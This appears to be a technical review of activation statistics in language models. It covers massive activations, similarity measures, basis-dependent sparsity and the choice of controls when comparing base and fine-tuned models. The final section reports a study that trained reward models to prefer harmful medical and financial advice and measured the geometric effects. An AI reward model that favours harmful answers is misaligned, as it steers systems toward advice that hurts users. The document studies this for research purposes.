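The effect on similarity scores was known before anyone used the term massive activation. In Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), *All Bark and No Bite*, the subject is "rogue dimensions", coordinates with a mean far from zero and a very high variance. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates,

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

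so one can ask how much each coordinate contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four transformers. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 supplied at least 99 per cent of the average similarity. In an older kind of word vector, Word2Vec, the top coordinate supplied 3 per cent.

A coordinate that was merely large and constant would push every similarity score towards 1 without changing how pairs rank. To test for this, they deleted the top coordinate and correlated the new scores with the old. In the eleventh layer of BERT, the new scores explained under 5 per cent of the variance in the old ones, so that one coordinate had largely determined which tokens counted as similar. Yet when they silenced coordinates one at a time, the ones that dominated similarity did not dominate the model's predictions.

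Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two sets of activations over many inputs at once, and researchers often use it to compare layers or models. Let $A$ and $B$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per coordinate and one column per input, after subtracting each coordinate's mean. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert AB^\top\rVert_F^2}{\lVert AA^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert BB^\top\rVert_F},$$

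where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 when the two sets match up to a rotation and a change of scale.

To see what it weights, let $B$ be a copy of $A$ that keeps only the top $k$ principal components, the directions along which $A$ varies most. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}.$$

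CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. If one direction has variance 100 and 99 others each have variance 1, deleting those 99 removes about half the total variance, but the CKA between the original and reduced activations is still $\sqrt{10000/10099} \approx 0.995$.

CKA is just as insensitive on real networks. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, smallest first. They had to delete 97 per cent of the components before the CKA distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts. By then, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier using that layer had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent (chance is 50). They conclude that CKA misses changes outside the top ten or so components.

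Another measure they tested, orthogonal Procrustes distance, rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It detected the deletion once about 85 per cent of the components were gone, when the classifier's accuracy was 70 per cent. Its weighting may explain the improvement. For the same kind of truncation, its overlap term uses plain variances, $\sqrt{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i/\sum_i\lambda_i}$, and falls to 0.71 in the example above.

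Massive activations make the problem worse when the inputs are tokens from whole texts. Subtracting the mean removes a constant only if every input has it, and only a few tokens have massive activations. Those tokens lie so far from the rest that they create their own top principal component. Li and Subramani found that in models with very large middle-layer activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two components explained 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in those layers. A high CKA score in those layers mostly means that both models have the same massive activations.

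### How massive activations arise, and why they return

An attention head must distribute weights that sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Models learn to put the surplus on a token with little content, usually the first, called an attention sink. Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations make this possible. Normalisation divides the sink token's activations by their root-mean-square size, which the massive activation almost entirely determines. The ordinary entries therefore shrink towards zero, and the token's normalised vector is nearly the same in every text. As a result, the token contributes a nearly constant value through attention. When Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with learned constants built into each attention head, it developed no massive activations and predicted text equally well.

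*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* follows the spikes through pretraining. The coordinates that carry them depend on the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in seed shared none of their top three coordinates. In the default run, the eventual top three were the largest from about step 4,000 of 143,000, and their share of the sink token's squared norm rose from 55 per cent at step 16,000 to 99 per cent at the end. Two models with the same architecture and data can therefore have outliers in different coordinates, though a fine-tuned model inherits its base's coordinates.

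Weight decay largely determines how the overall scale of activations changes. When training of a 51-million-parameter model continued from near the peak, the median activation kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11 per cent with it, even at a constant learning rate. Different statistics can also move in opposite directions. In one layer, the largest activation peaked halfway through training and then declined, but its ratio to the median rose throughout, to about 400, because the median was falling faster. None of these experiments involved fine-tuning, but they suggest that the optimiser's settings can change such statistics whatever the training text is about. A control fine-tune could check this.

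Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, found massive activations even in a model that separates its workspace from its answer. This suggests that they don't arise only because one stream has to serve as both. In this model, layers can overwrite one stream, while a second, protected stream accumulates what the model will finally read out. The outlier appeared in the protected stream. At 290 million parameters, that stream's most prominent coordinate was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard transformer. However, the coordinate was more specific to the first token than in the standard transformer, and its size at that token was 3.4 times its average. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream raised that ratio to 4.7.

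Vemula takes this as evidence that the model needs the outlier, which seems too strong. The protected stream receives its content from the scratchpad through a map that starts training as a copy, and the outlier occupies the same coordinate in both, so it may have been carried over with everything else. In the same experiments, normalising the vectors that attention compares reduced the outlier from 28 to 7 times the median and removed its tendency to appear at the first token, with a similar prediction error. The model apparently doesn't need an outlier of the usual size if the architecture provides another way to do the same job.

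### Whether fine-tuning moves them

Most direct evidence suggests that instruction tuning barely changes massive activations. Sun and colleagues compared several LLaMA2 and Mistral models with their chat versions and found largely the same values at the same positions. The exception was Mixtral-8x7B, where the massive activations at line breaks disappeared after tuning.

Chen and colleagues give figures for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

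| Model | Peak in the base model | Peak in the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 7,968 | 7,968 |
| 7B | 13,248 | 13,312 |
| 32B | 30,848 | 22,144 |

The rise at 7B is too small to interpret because it is only one rounding step. All the published peaks are values that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent exactly, and near 13,000 such values are 64 apart. The 28 per cent fall at 32B is real and came from the late layers. In the middle layers, where the high values persist from layer to layer, tuning changed the peaks very little at any model size.

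The norm at the spike token depends mostly on a handful of coordinates. The smallest model's other coordinates could have changed a great deal with little effect on the norm, as in the toy example. Norms at this token are therefore weak evidence that instruction tuning did nothing to the smallest model or that it greatly weakened late-layer processing in the largest.

Longer or broader further training may change peak activations more. The vision-language version of the 7B model has a peak of 8,256, 38 per cent below the text-only base. In Ling-mini, another model family, the peak rose by 34 per cent between 5 and 20 trillion tokens of training. The released models being compared differed in several aspects of their training, so these comparisons don't show what caused the changes.

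### Taking outliers out of the measurement

The simplest remedy is to drop the first token. This is enough for LLaMA2-13B, where massive activations occur nowhere else, but not for LLaMA2-7B, where they also occur at full stops and line breaks. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-3 and Falcon models at words such as "polished" and "cold". It is more reliable to exclude from both models every token that has a massive activation in either. If tokens were excluded from each model separately, a case like Mixtral's would leave line breaks in the tuned model's average but not in the base model's. Neither approach affects outlier dimensions, which are large at many tokens.

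Standardising deals with outlier dimensions by subtracting each coordinate's mean across tokens and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate varies on the same scale. Timkey and van Schijndel report that, after standardising, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgements of word similarity and an apparent loss of quality in late layers disappeared. When two models are compared, standardising each with its own mean and standard deviation makes the average activation difference zero by construction and hides any growth in a coordinate's spread. Using the base model's values for both preserves these changes. Tokens with massive activations should be removed before the mean and standard deviation are computed, because one value of 1,000 among a hundred tokens gives its coordinate a standard deviation of about 100 and compresses the differences among its other values.

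Rank statistics such as Spearman's correlation replace each entry with its position in the ordering, so an entry of 1,000 counts only as the largest. If the ordinary entries differ from one another and include both positive and negative values, reversing all their signs takes the rank correlation close to −1, whereas cosine similarity can stay near 1. But doubling every entry leaves the ranks unchanged, so rank statistics can show that a pattern changed but not that activations grew. The median absolute value is a simple way to measure size. In the toy vector, it doubles when the ordinary entries double and is unaffected by the drift in the large one.

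Removing the top principal components, or the top few coordinates, is more drastic. The researcher has to remove the same directions from both models, since otherwise the remaining activations lie in different spaces. Removal can also discard the effect under study, because fine-tuning may act along a high-variance direction. Reporting the result with and without those directions would show whether this happened.

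One objection to all of these remedies is that the model depends on the outliers, so a statistic that leaves them out seems to miss something important. Setting just four massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B increased its prediction error enormously and cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69 to 37 per cent. Zeroing the same number of typical activations did no harm.

The dependence varies a lot between models, however. Owen and colleagues found that the same intervention raised perplexity from 7.3 to more than 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B but only from 4.9 to 5.3 in Falcon-2-11B. They found no clear sign that distinguishes the two cases. Zeroing an entry also changes the rest of the vector. In the toy vector, removing the large entry makes every other entry 16 times larger after normalisation, which may cause some of the damage.

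Replacing massive activations with their average values did almost no harm in any model that either team tested. The models depend on these values being present, but the small variations from text to text carry almost no information. A statistic meant to describe how a model represents its input can therefore leave them out, since computing it doesn't alter the model. Their size in each model still belongs in the report as a separate figure, because a fine-tune that shifted them would change the constant that attention relies on. It is unclear how large a shift would matter, because these experiments tested only replacement with zero or with the average, and the 28 per cent fall in Qwen2.5-32B lies between the two.

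## Sparsity depends on the choice of axes

Whether a coordinate is an outlier depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes can spread one large value over thousands of coordinates without changing the vector's length. For example, a rotation can turn $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ into $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Both vectors have a norm of 1, but the number of non-zero entries rises from one to four, and the L1 size (the sum of the entries' absolute values) rises from 1 to 2. The third premise, that the number does not depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, therefore holds for the norm but not for sparsity.

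### Measures that need no threshold

The basic sparsity count requires a cut-off. Other measures avoid one by describing how unevenly a vector's size is distributed over its $d$ entries. The simplest is the ratio of the L1 size to the norm, which runs from 1 when a single entry is non-zero to $\sqrt{d}$ when all entries are equally large. The Hoyer index rescales this ratio so that 1 means a single non-zero entry and 0 means equal entries. Kurtosis compares the average fourth power of the entries with the square of their average square, which gives the largest entries by far the most weight. (The version here assumes that the entries average about zero.)

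$$\mathrm{Hoyer}(h) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert h\rVert_1/\lVert h\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}-1}, \qquad \mathrm{Kurt}(h) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2\right)^2}$$

Top-k energy is the share of the squared norm that the largest k per cent of entries hold.

| Measure | $(1,0,0,0)$ | $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ | Random direction, large $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 size divided by norm | 1 | 2 | about $0.8\sqrt{d}$ |
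| Hoyer index | 1 | 0 | about 0.2 |
| Kurtosis | 4 | 1 | about 3 |
| Top-25% energy | 1 | 0.25 | about 0.72 |

The last column is a useful reference because a random rotation turns every vector, however sparse, into a random direction. Multiplying a vector by a constant changes none of these measures, but outlier dimensions do affect them. The earlier toy vector, with 4,095 ones and a single 1,000, has a Hoyer index of 0.94, but without the 1,000 the index is 0.

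### A rotation that the weights can absorb

Let $R$ be a rotation matrix, so that $R^\top R = I$. Take an RMSNorm transformer whose gains are already merged into the matrices that follow them, and change its weights in two ways:

1. Replace every embedding $e$ with $Re$, and every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $RW$. This rotates each contribution to the stream in the same way, so the stream becomes $Rh$.
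2. Replace every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream, including the unembedding, with $WR^\top$.

RMSNorm divides by a quantity that depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves, so $\mathrm{Norm}(Rh) = R\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)$. A reading matrix then produces

$$WR^\top R\,\mathrm{Norm}(h) = W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h),$$

exactly as before. The attention weights, the neuron activations and the logits all stay the same.

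Suppose the stream is the two-dimensional vector $(3, 4)$ and a neuron reads it with weights $(1, 1)$, which gives an input of 7. One rotation takes the stream to $(5, 0)$ and the neuron's weights to $(1.4, -0.2)$. The stream now has one non-zero entry instead of two, but the neuron's input is still 7. Normalisation would divide the input by the same number before and after the rotation.

The gains must be merged first because each one acts on a single coordinate. This is not always possible. In Gemma 2, the gain on each block's normalised output comes after the division, so it cannot be merged into the preceding matrix. In such a model, the architecture gives the axes a limited special role.

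The same substitution fails for MLP neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative values with zero. If two neurons have inputs $(1, -1)$, their outputs are $(1, 0)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees gives $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU doesn't change. Rotating back then gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, so the network computes something different.

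*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists the changes that preserve the function of a bias-free ReLU transformer with RMSNorm. The only such changes to MLP neurons are positive rescaling and reordering, and reordering leaves any count unchanged. More changes are possible in an attention head, since its value vectors can be rotated without changing the function if the output matrix reverses the rotation.

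A per-coordinate count has a definite meaning for MLP neurons after the nonlinearity, if the threshold is sensible, and for logits, where each coordinate stands for a token. In the residual stream or a head's value vectors, rotating the axes can change the count, and the architecture gives no reason to prefer one rotation over another.

### The axes that training prefers

Training may favor some axes even if the architecture treats them all alike. If a model's features pointed in random directions, each would spread over all the coordinates, and outlier dimensions would be very unlikely. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, Anthropic, 2023) examines this in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in size on at least one token in a batch of about 131,000.

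They then computed the kurtosis of each token's vector and averaged over tokens. The average was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation. A kurtosis above 3 shows that the axes are special, but a value of 3 doesn't rule this out, because it could also come from axis-aligned features whose activations follow a normal distribution.

Elhage and colleagues first ruled out normalisation as the cause of the heavy tails, because a version of RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates left the tails at least as heavy. To test whether rounding error was the cause, they rotated a trained model's weights, which raised its loss slightly, but by much less than the difference between random seeds. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks, and these matched the ordinary model's loss. When every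 block used the same rotation, the stream's kurtosis fell to about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates where the blocks did their computation. With a different rotation at every read and write, the tails nearly vanished. Alignment with the coordinate axes is evidently not necessary for the model's performance and looks like a side effect of training.

That left Adam, the standard optimiser, as the most likely cause. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients, so its path depends on the axes. If the gradient is $(3, 4)$, Adam's first step is roughly along $(1, 1)$, ignoring the minus sign. In the rotated axes of the earlier example, the same gradient is $(5, 0)$ and the step is along $(1, 0)$, which rotates back to $(0.6, 0.8)$. Ordinary gradient descent moves along $(3, 4)$ in both cases. Elhage and colleagues called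 their attribution to Adam provisional, since an unidentified mechanism could also contribute.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, adds support for the mechanism. He trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. Each pair remained indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam the two models diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56 per cent. They also diverge when Adam trains LoRA adapters, so this can happen in fine-tuning. Muon, a newer optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole, is unaffected by such rotations.

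The choice of axes can also change what a model learns. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) examines a classification problem on which earlier work had found Adam better than gradient descent. Rotating the data even slightly left Adam's decision boundary further from the ideal one than gradient descent's, and this held for almost all angles.

These experiments do not establish that Adam causes the heavy tails in the residual stream. A direct test would compare the kurtosis of two models trained identically except that one used Adam and the other Muon. The answer matters for fine-tuning studies because developers are moving towards optimisers that depend less on the stored axes. For example, *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) rotates the gradients before each update and reports pretraining 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as with AdamW, a common variant of Adam.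 If Adam creates axis alignment, using it to fine-tune a model pretrained with one of these newer optimisers could make the residual stream look sparser, whatever the fine-tuning data contained.

### Separately trained models

If every coordinate had its own job, two models trained from different random seeds might do the same jobs in different coordinates, and reordering the coordinates would match them up. McCann looked for such a match among nine Pythia-70m models that had been trained independently. He ran pairs of models on the same text and fitted the rotation that best aligned their activations. With centred activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$, one row per token, this rotation has a closed form:

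$$X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad R = UV^\top,$$

where the first equation is a singular value decomposition. $R$ minimises the distance $\lVert XR - Y\rVert_F$.

A sparse autoencoder trained on one model failed on the others at most layers. Its explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across locations. A negative value means that its reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average activation. After the rotation, explained variance ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

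The fitted rotations were also very far from the identity matrix $I$, which would leave the axes alone. For any rotation in $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R - I\rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R).$$

The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so its expected distance from the identity is about $\sqrt{2d}$, or 32.00 for Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions. McCann's fitted rotations averaged 31.99. A random reordering of the coordinates would give nearly the same distance, so he also searched for the reordering closest to each fitted rotation. The distance to that reordering was still 29.6, about the same as for a random matrix.

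This is consistent with the kurtosis result, because a few outlier coordinates can greatly raise kurtosis, while the distance from the identity counts all 512 dimensions equally. Most of the stream could lie in arbitrary directions while a few features follow the axes.

However, one of McCann's figures is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. He trained a separate autoencoder on each model, and the directions in their dictionaries matched with an average cosine above 0.9 at the intermediate layers, without any rotation. Random rotations should reduce even the best matches to about 0.2. Starting the autoencoders from the same random values might explain the close match, but he treats it as a sign that their output directions align while their input directions do not. The reconstruction failures are better evidence that the axes differ.

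Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, reached a similar result with models of 125 million parameters. Two of them, trained from different seeds, represented the same concepts in directions about 90 degrees apart, even after he aligned the directions their unembeddings read. He could also choose random axes before training and get the model to adopt them in its earlier layers, with no loss on his benchmarks. Both studies used small models, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to large ones. Still, a difference in residual-stream sparsity between two separately trained models is weak evidence of how many concepts each represents.

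### Models from the same lineage

A fine-tuned model, by contrast, inherits its base's axes, which is a good reply to the rotation argument and the main one. Rotating the whole stream would require coordinated changes to the embeddings and to every matrix that reads from or writes to it. Those changes would leave the loss the same, so training doesn't favor them. LoRA usually leaves the embeddings frozen, so the stream's starting vectors keep their exact coordinates. Kissane and colleagues also found that most base-model dictionaries work on the chat version, which suggests that axes tend to survive fine-tuning.

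Long training can move the axes, though. McCann found a distance of 16.81 between the axes at steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single Pythia-70m run, about half the value for unrelated axes. Applying a fitted rotation raised the explained variance of a dictionary carried between these checkpoints from −0.86 to 0.73. This is probably an extreme case, because fine-tuning is usually far shorter and the model was still learning much of what it would represent at step 3,000.

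A researcher can check directly whether the fine-tuned model inherited the base model's axes by running both models on the same tokens, excluding tokens with massive activations, and fitting $R$ as above. For a model 4,096 wide, the distance between $R$ and the identity would be near 0 if the axes had not changed and about 90 if they were unrelated.

The raw distance can mislead, because activations barely constrain the rotation in directions where they hardly vary. In McCann's other model, a small one trained on bracket sequences, two checkpoints of one run differed by 10.4 at the input embedding, close to the 11.3 expected for unrelated axes in 64 dimensions. Yet a dictionary carried from one checkpoint to the other still explained at least 90 per cent of the variance. The vectors at the input combine nine token embeddings with six position signals, so they occupy at most 15 of the 64 dimensions.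 McCann attributes the large distance to drift at the input, but arbitrary choices in the other 49 dimensions would give a distance of about $\sqrt{2 \times 49} \approx 9.9$ without any real drift.

It is therefore better to fit the rotation only in directions where both models' activations vary substantially, and to report how much it improves the match on held-out text. Oskin recommends comparing such fits with a matched control, since angles near 90 degrees are common in high dimensions. He also inserted a known rotation into a network, and the method recovered it.

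The fitted rotation can also depend on the text used for the fit. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) finds that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B have similar activations on web text, but that their late layers differ on instructions. A change of axes is built into the weights, so it would appear on both kinds of text. If the rotation is close to the identity on web text but not on instructions, fine-tuning more likely changed how the model processes instructions than changed its axes.

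Using the same axes makes the two counts comparable, but neither is a count of concepts. Suppose the base model represents one concept as $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, and fine-tuning adds a second concept in the perpendicular direction $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$. The sum is $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. The number of non-zero entries falls from four to two and the Hoyer index rises from 0 to 0.59, so the vector has become sparser although it now represents twice as many concepts. A few outlier dimensions can also cause most of the change in sparsity, even when the axes are shared.

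### Are activations sparser on harder inputs?

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, interpret sparsity as a sign that an input is difficult or unfamiliar. They measured the residual stream after the last layer, at the final token of the prompt, mainly in Qwen2.5 models. Top-k energy rose with harder mathematics problems, more wrong answer options, longer contexts and prompts that contradicted what the model had learned. They conclude that a model uses a more concentrated set of features on harder inputs.

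After a random rotation, every one of these vectors would have a top-5% energy of about 0.28, whether the input was easy or hard. The trend therefore depends entirely on how closely the vectors align with the stored axes, and the conclusion about features follows only if those axes correspond to features. At the last layer, the unembedding directions are more likely to be meaningful than the stored axes, and the two need not coincide.

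Outlier dimensions may explain much of the trend. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top-5% energy was 0.57 when the question followed a related sentence and 0.76 when it followed a single random word. Both figures are far above 0.28, so some coordinates dominate in both cases, and modest growth in the largest few could produce the difference. Repeating the analysis without those coordinates would test this. Some comparisons, including the one that adds answer options, also vary the prompt's length as well as its difficulty.

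Jin and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial set of linked facts. In the largest, the top-5% energy for training examples rose from 0.275 to about 0.318 and then fell to 0.278. They describe this as feature selection followed by consolidation. But the first and last values are almost what a random direction gives, so the model's activations became slightly aligned with the axes and then mostly lost that alignment. We can't infer from the curve how many features the model was using.

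Their theoretical account has a related problem, because its proof concerns the mean absolute value of the activations. In the first phase, weight decay lowers this value by shrinking the activations. If every entry shrank by the same factor, the mean absolute value would fall but top-k energy would stay the same. The proof therefore explains why the activations get smaller, which may or may not make them sparser.

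The measure needs no threshold, is unaffected by uniform scaling, and gives similar trends whether it uses the top 5 or the top 10 per cent. The choice of activation function matters less here than for neurons, since none acts directly on the residual stream. However, the correlation between problem difficulty and top-5% energy depends heavily on the layer. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was 0.27 at the last layer and −0.07 at layer 8. At the last layer of the 3-billion-parameter model, it was 0.13, so difficulty accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation among individual problems.

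Most of these comparisons are within one model, so the axes are the same and the regularity may well be real. It may also be useful even without an interpretation. Choosing worked examples by their sparsity gave 76.6 per cent accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 75.2 per cent for an existing method, a difference of only seven problems out of 500.

### Counting inactive neurons

For MLP neurons the axes are well defined, and the main difficulty is the threshold. In *TuneAhead*, Luo and colleagues measure the share of hidden activations smaller than a fixed $\epsilon$, averaged over a short trial run. They take high sparsity as a sign that a dataset is narrow or templated, and excessive sparsity as a sign of unused capacity. But scaling a neuron's activations down also pushes more of them below a fixed threshold, so the measure cannot distinguish either case from rescaling. The meaning of a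 change in sparsity also depends on the activation function.

In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters with either ReLU or SiLU, a smooth activation function common in current models. As the amount of training data increased, activations became sparser in the ReLU models and denser in the SiLU models. So a rise in sparsity does not have a fixed meaning, even when more data is the only cause.

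Their measure avoids a fixed threshold on activations. For each layer, it collects a set $D$ of neurons that write the shortest vectors to the stream, and computes the relative error from leaving them out:

$$\frac{\left\lVert \sum_{u\in D} n_u w_u\right\rVert_2}{\left\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)\right\rVert_2}.$$

The set grows until this error reaches a level common to all layers, chosen so that the model's perplexity rises by 1 per cent. Rescaling single neurons does not change this measure, nor does rotating or uniformly rescaling the stream. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, the measure classified 61 per cent fewer neurons as active than a count of non-zero values did, which indicates that many non-zero activations contribute very little.

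*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* takes a similar approach, setting the smallest entries to zero. It defines critical sparsity as the largest share of entries a model can lose while keeping at least 99 per cent of its performance. Critical sparsity varies considerably between tasks, so base and fine-tuned models need to be compared on the same tasks. The method also applies to the vectors entering the MLP, but a high critical sparsity there does not show that the representation is sparse. In a vector with a random direction, the smaller half of the entries by magnitude holds only about 7 per cent of the squared norm, so a model might lose them with little harm.

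Even a well-chosen threshold does not identify the cause of sparsity. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) trace much of it to the optimisation itself. They prove that, near a random starting point, the expected gradient pushes later weights downwards because ReLU outputs are never negative. More neuron inputs then fall below zero, and ReLU turns them into exact zeros. In a small GPT model, nearly 90 per cent of activations ended up at zero. The weights also drifted downwards in a simple network trained on random inputs with random targets, where there was nothing meaningful to learn.

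The drift is strongest in the first training steps after random initialisation, so fine-tuning may not repeat it. But because of this drift, high sparsity in a base model may not necessarily reflect specialised neurons or anything else about the training data.

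## Choosing what to compare with

If ordinary optimisation can make activations sparse even when there is nothing to learn, a change that appears after fine-tuning may have little to do with the fine-tuning data. The fourth premise is that the difference comes from the training content in question, not from the inputs or from training as such. Whether this is true depends on four choices that researchers often make without comment: the earlier checkpoint, the inputs, the control, and the layers and token positions. Changing any of them can create or remove a difference.

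### Which earlier checkpoint

Suppose a model's mean activation norm at some layer is 50 after pretraining, 60 after supervised fine-tuning, 54 after DPO and 57 after reinforcement learning. The final model's norm is 6 per cent higher than the DPO checkpoint's, 5 per cent lower than the supervised checkpoint's and 14 per cent higher than the pretrained model's. Only the 6 per cent increase describes the change during reinforcement learning. If a developer hasn't released the checkpoint just before the stage of interest, a comparison with an earlier checkpoint measures the combined effect of all the stages since then.

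Some statistics also drift during pretraining, and how much they drift depends on the model family. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) defines a score that runs from 1, when the residual stream looks the same at every layer, to the number of layers, when no two layers resemble each other. It reports how far a model's score falls below the score it would have if what each layer wrote were unrelated to what the others wrote. In Pythia-1.4B this shortfall shrank from about 44 per cent after 2 billion tokens of pretraining to 26 per cent after 300 billion. In OLMo-2 7B it stayed at 40 to 41 per cent between 412 billion and 3.5 trillion tokens. If a statistic is still drifting when fine-tuning starts, some of its later change may be the same drift. Continuing the original pretraining for an equal number of steps would show how much.

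### Which inputs

Running both models on the same text isolates the effect of the weights. Letting each model write its own answer is closer to how people use the models, but it mixes the effect of the weights with that of the text. Write $S(m, t)$ for the value of a statistic when model $m$ processes text $t$, with $b$ for the base model and $f$ for the fine-tuned one. Then

$$S(f,t_f) - S(b,t_b) = \big[S(f,t_f) - S(b,t_f)\big] + \big[S(b,t_f) - S(b,t_b)\big].$$

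The first bracket compares the two models on the fine-tuned model's answers. The second compares two sets of answers inside the base model, so changes in the weights can't contribute to it. If the second bracket accounts for the whole difference, the base model shows the same rise when it processes the fine-tuned model's answers.

Two models that differ only slightly can still write very different text. Qwen Pilot's *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, found that the trained model's next-token predictions were almost identical to the base model's at most positions and differed at a small set of decision points. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the performance gain. A single different word can thus change the reasoning that follows, and the models' activations then differ at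 every later token because they are processing different text.

Chat formatting raises a similar problem. A chat model has seen the template's special markers in every training conversation, while a base model may never have seen them. With the template, the comparison includes the base model's unfamiliarity with the format. Without it, the chat model is working outside its usual conditions, and behaviour tied to the format may not appear. It is best to measure both ways, since growth that appears only under the template is a narrower finding than growth on all text. (Crosscoders face the same issue, because some of the latents they mark as chat-specific respond mainly to template tokens.)

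### Which control

A control shows how large a difference would have appeared anyway. Researchers use several kinds, which answer different questions.

| Control | Shared with the fine-tuned model | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Same training, new random seed | Everything except chance | Variation between runs |
| Control fine-tune | Starting model, method, number of steps | Effects of training as such |
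| Same data, another training method | Starting model, content | Effects peculiar to one method |
| Random weights | Architecture, inputs | Effects that need no learning |

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* contains a good example of a control fine-tune. It concerns reward models, which replace the unembedding with a single vector (the scalar head) and output a score for a whole response. The researchers trained two such models, built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the harmful answer was labelled "preferred". For the control, they used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled "preferred". The adapter settings, optimiser and number of steps were the same. Before training, the Llama reward model had almost no preference between more and less polite answers, so the control fine-tune also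 trained it on something new.

The table gives results on 799 new pairs. The norms are for the harmful answers at the last token, where the head computes the score. Collinearity is the norm of the mean vector divided by the mean of the norms, so it approaches 1 as the vectors become parallel.

| | Base | Politeness control | Harmful medical | Harmful financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: mean of the norms | 146.42 | 145.64 | 145.64 | 145.55 |
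| Llama: norm of the mean | 144.41 | 145.48 | 145.56 | 145.45 |
| Llama: collinearity | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Llama: angle between sound and harmful answers | 27.6° | 4.0° | 3.6° | 4.0° |
| Llama: harmful answer scored higher | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Qwen: mean of the norms | 136.57 | 131.39 | 132.23 | 129.44 |
| Qwen: collinearity | 0.975 | 0.992 | 0.977 | 0.991 |
| Qwen: harmful answer scored higher | 0% | 7.3% | 91.5% | 95.7% |

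In the Llama model, all three fine-tunes lowered the mean of the norms by about half a per cent and raised the norm of the mean by 0.7 to 0.8 per cent. The two can move in opposite directions because the vectors became more nearly parallel. In the Qwen model, the control, which was trained on politeness, reduced the mean norm by 3.8 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for the medical run and 5.2 per cent for the financial one. Without the control, a researcher could have reported a geometric signature of harmful training that politeness training also produces in nearly the same form. The harmful runs did differ from the control by a rotation of about a degree, which put harmful answers closer than sound ones to the direction of the scalar head.

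The agreement in norms is weaker evidence than the agreement in angles. The head multiplies these vectors directly, so they are probably the output of the final normalisation, which fixes their size apart from the effect of unequal gains. No training run could have changed their norms much. Normalisation does not limit the angle between two answers, and that angle collapsed under the control as well.

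The researchers document flaws in the control. The politer answers were 29 per cent longer than the alternatives and contained 37 per cent more hedging words, and 41 per cent of them had an exclamation mark, while none of the alternatives did. In the harmful sets, the preferred answers were slightly shorter than the rejected ones. These mismatches weaken a finding of similarity between the control and the harmful runs less than they would weaken a finding of difference. Length or punctuation could explain a difference, but to produce the similarity they would have had to match the effect of harmful content by coincidence. Nearly every configuration was run only once, so the small differences between columns can't be interpreted. A run with randomly assigned labels would show whether the angle shrinks even when the model has no consistent preference to learn.

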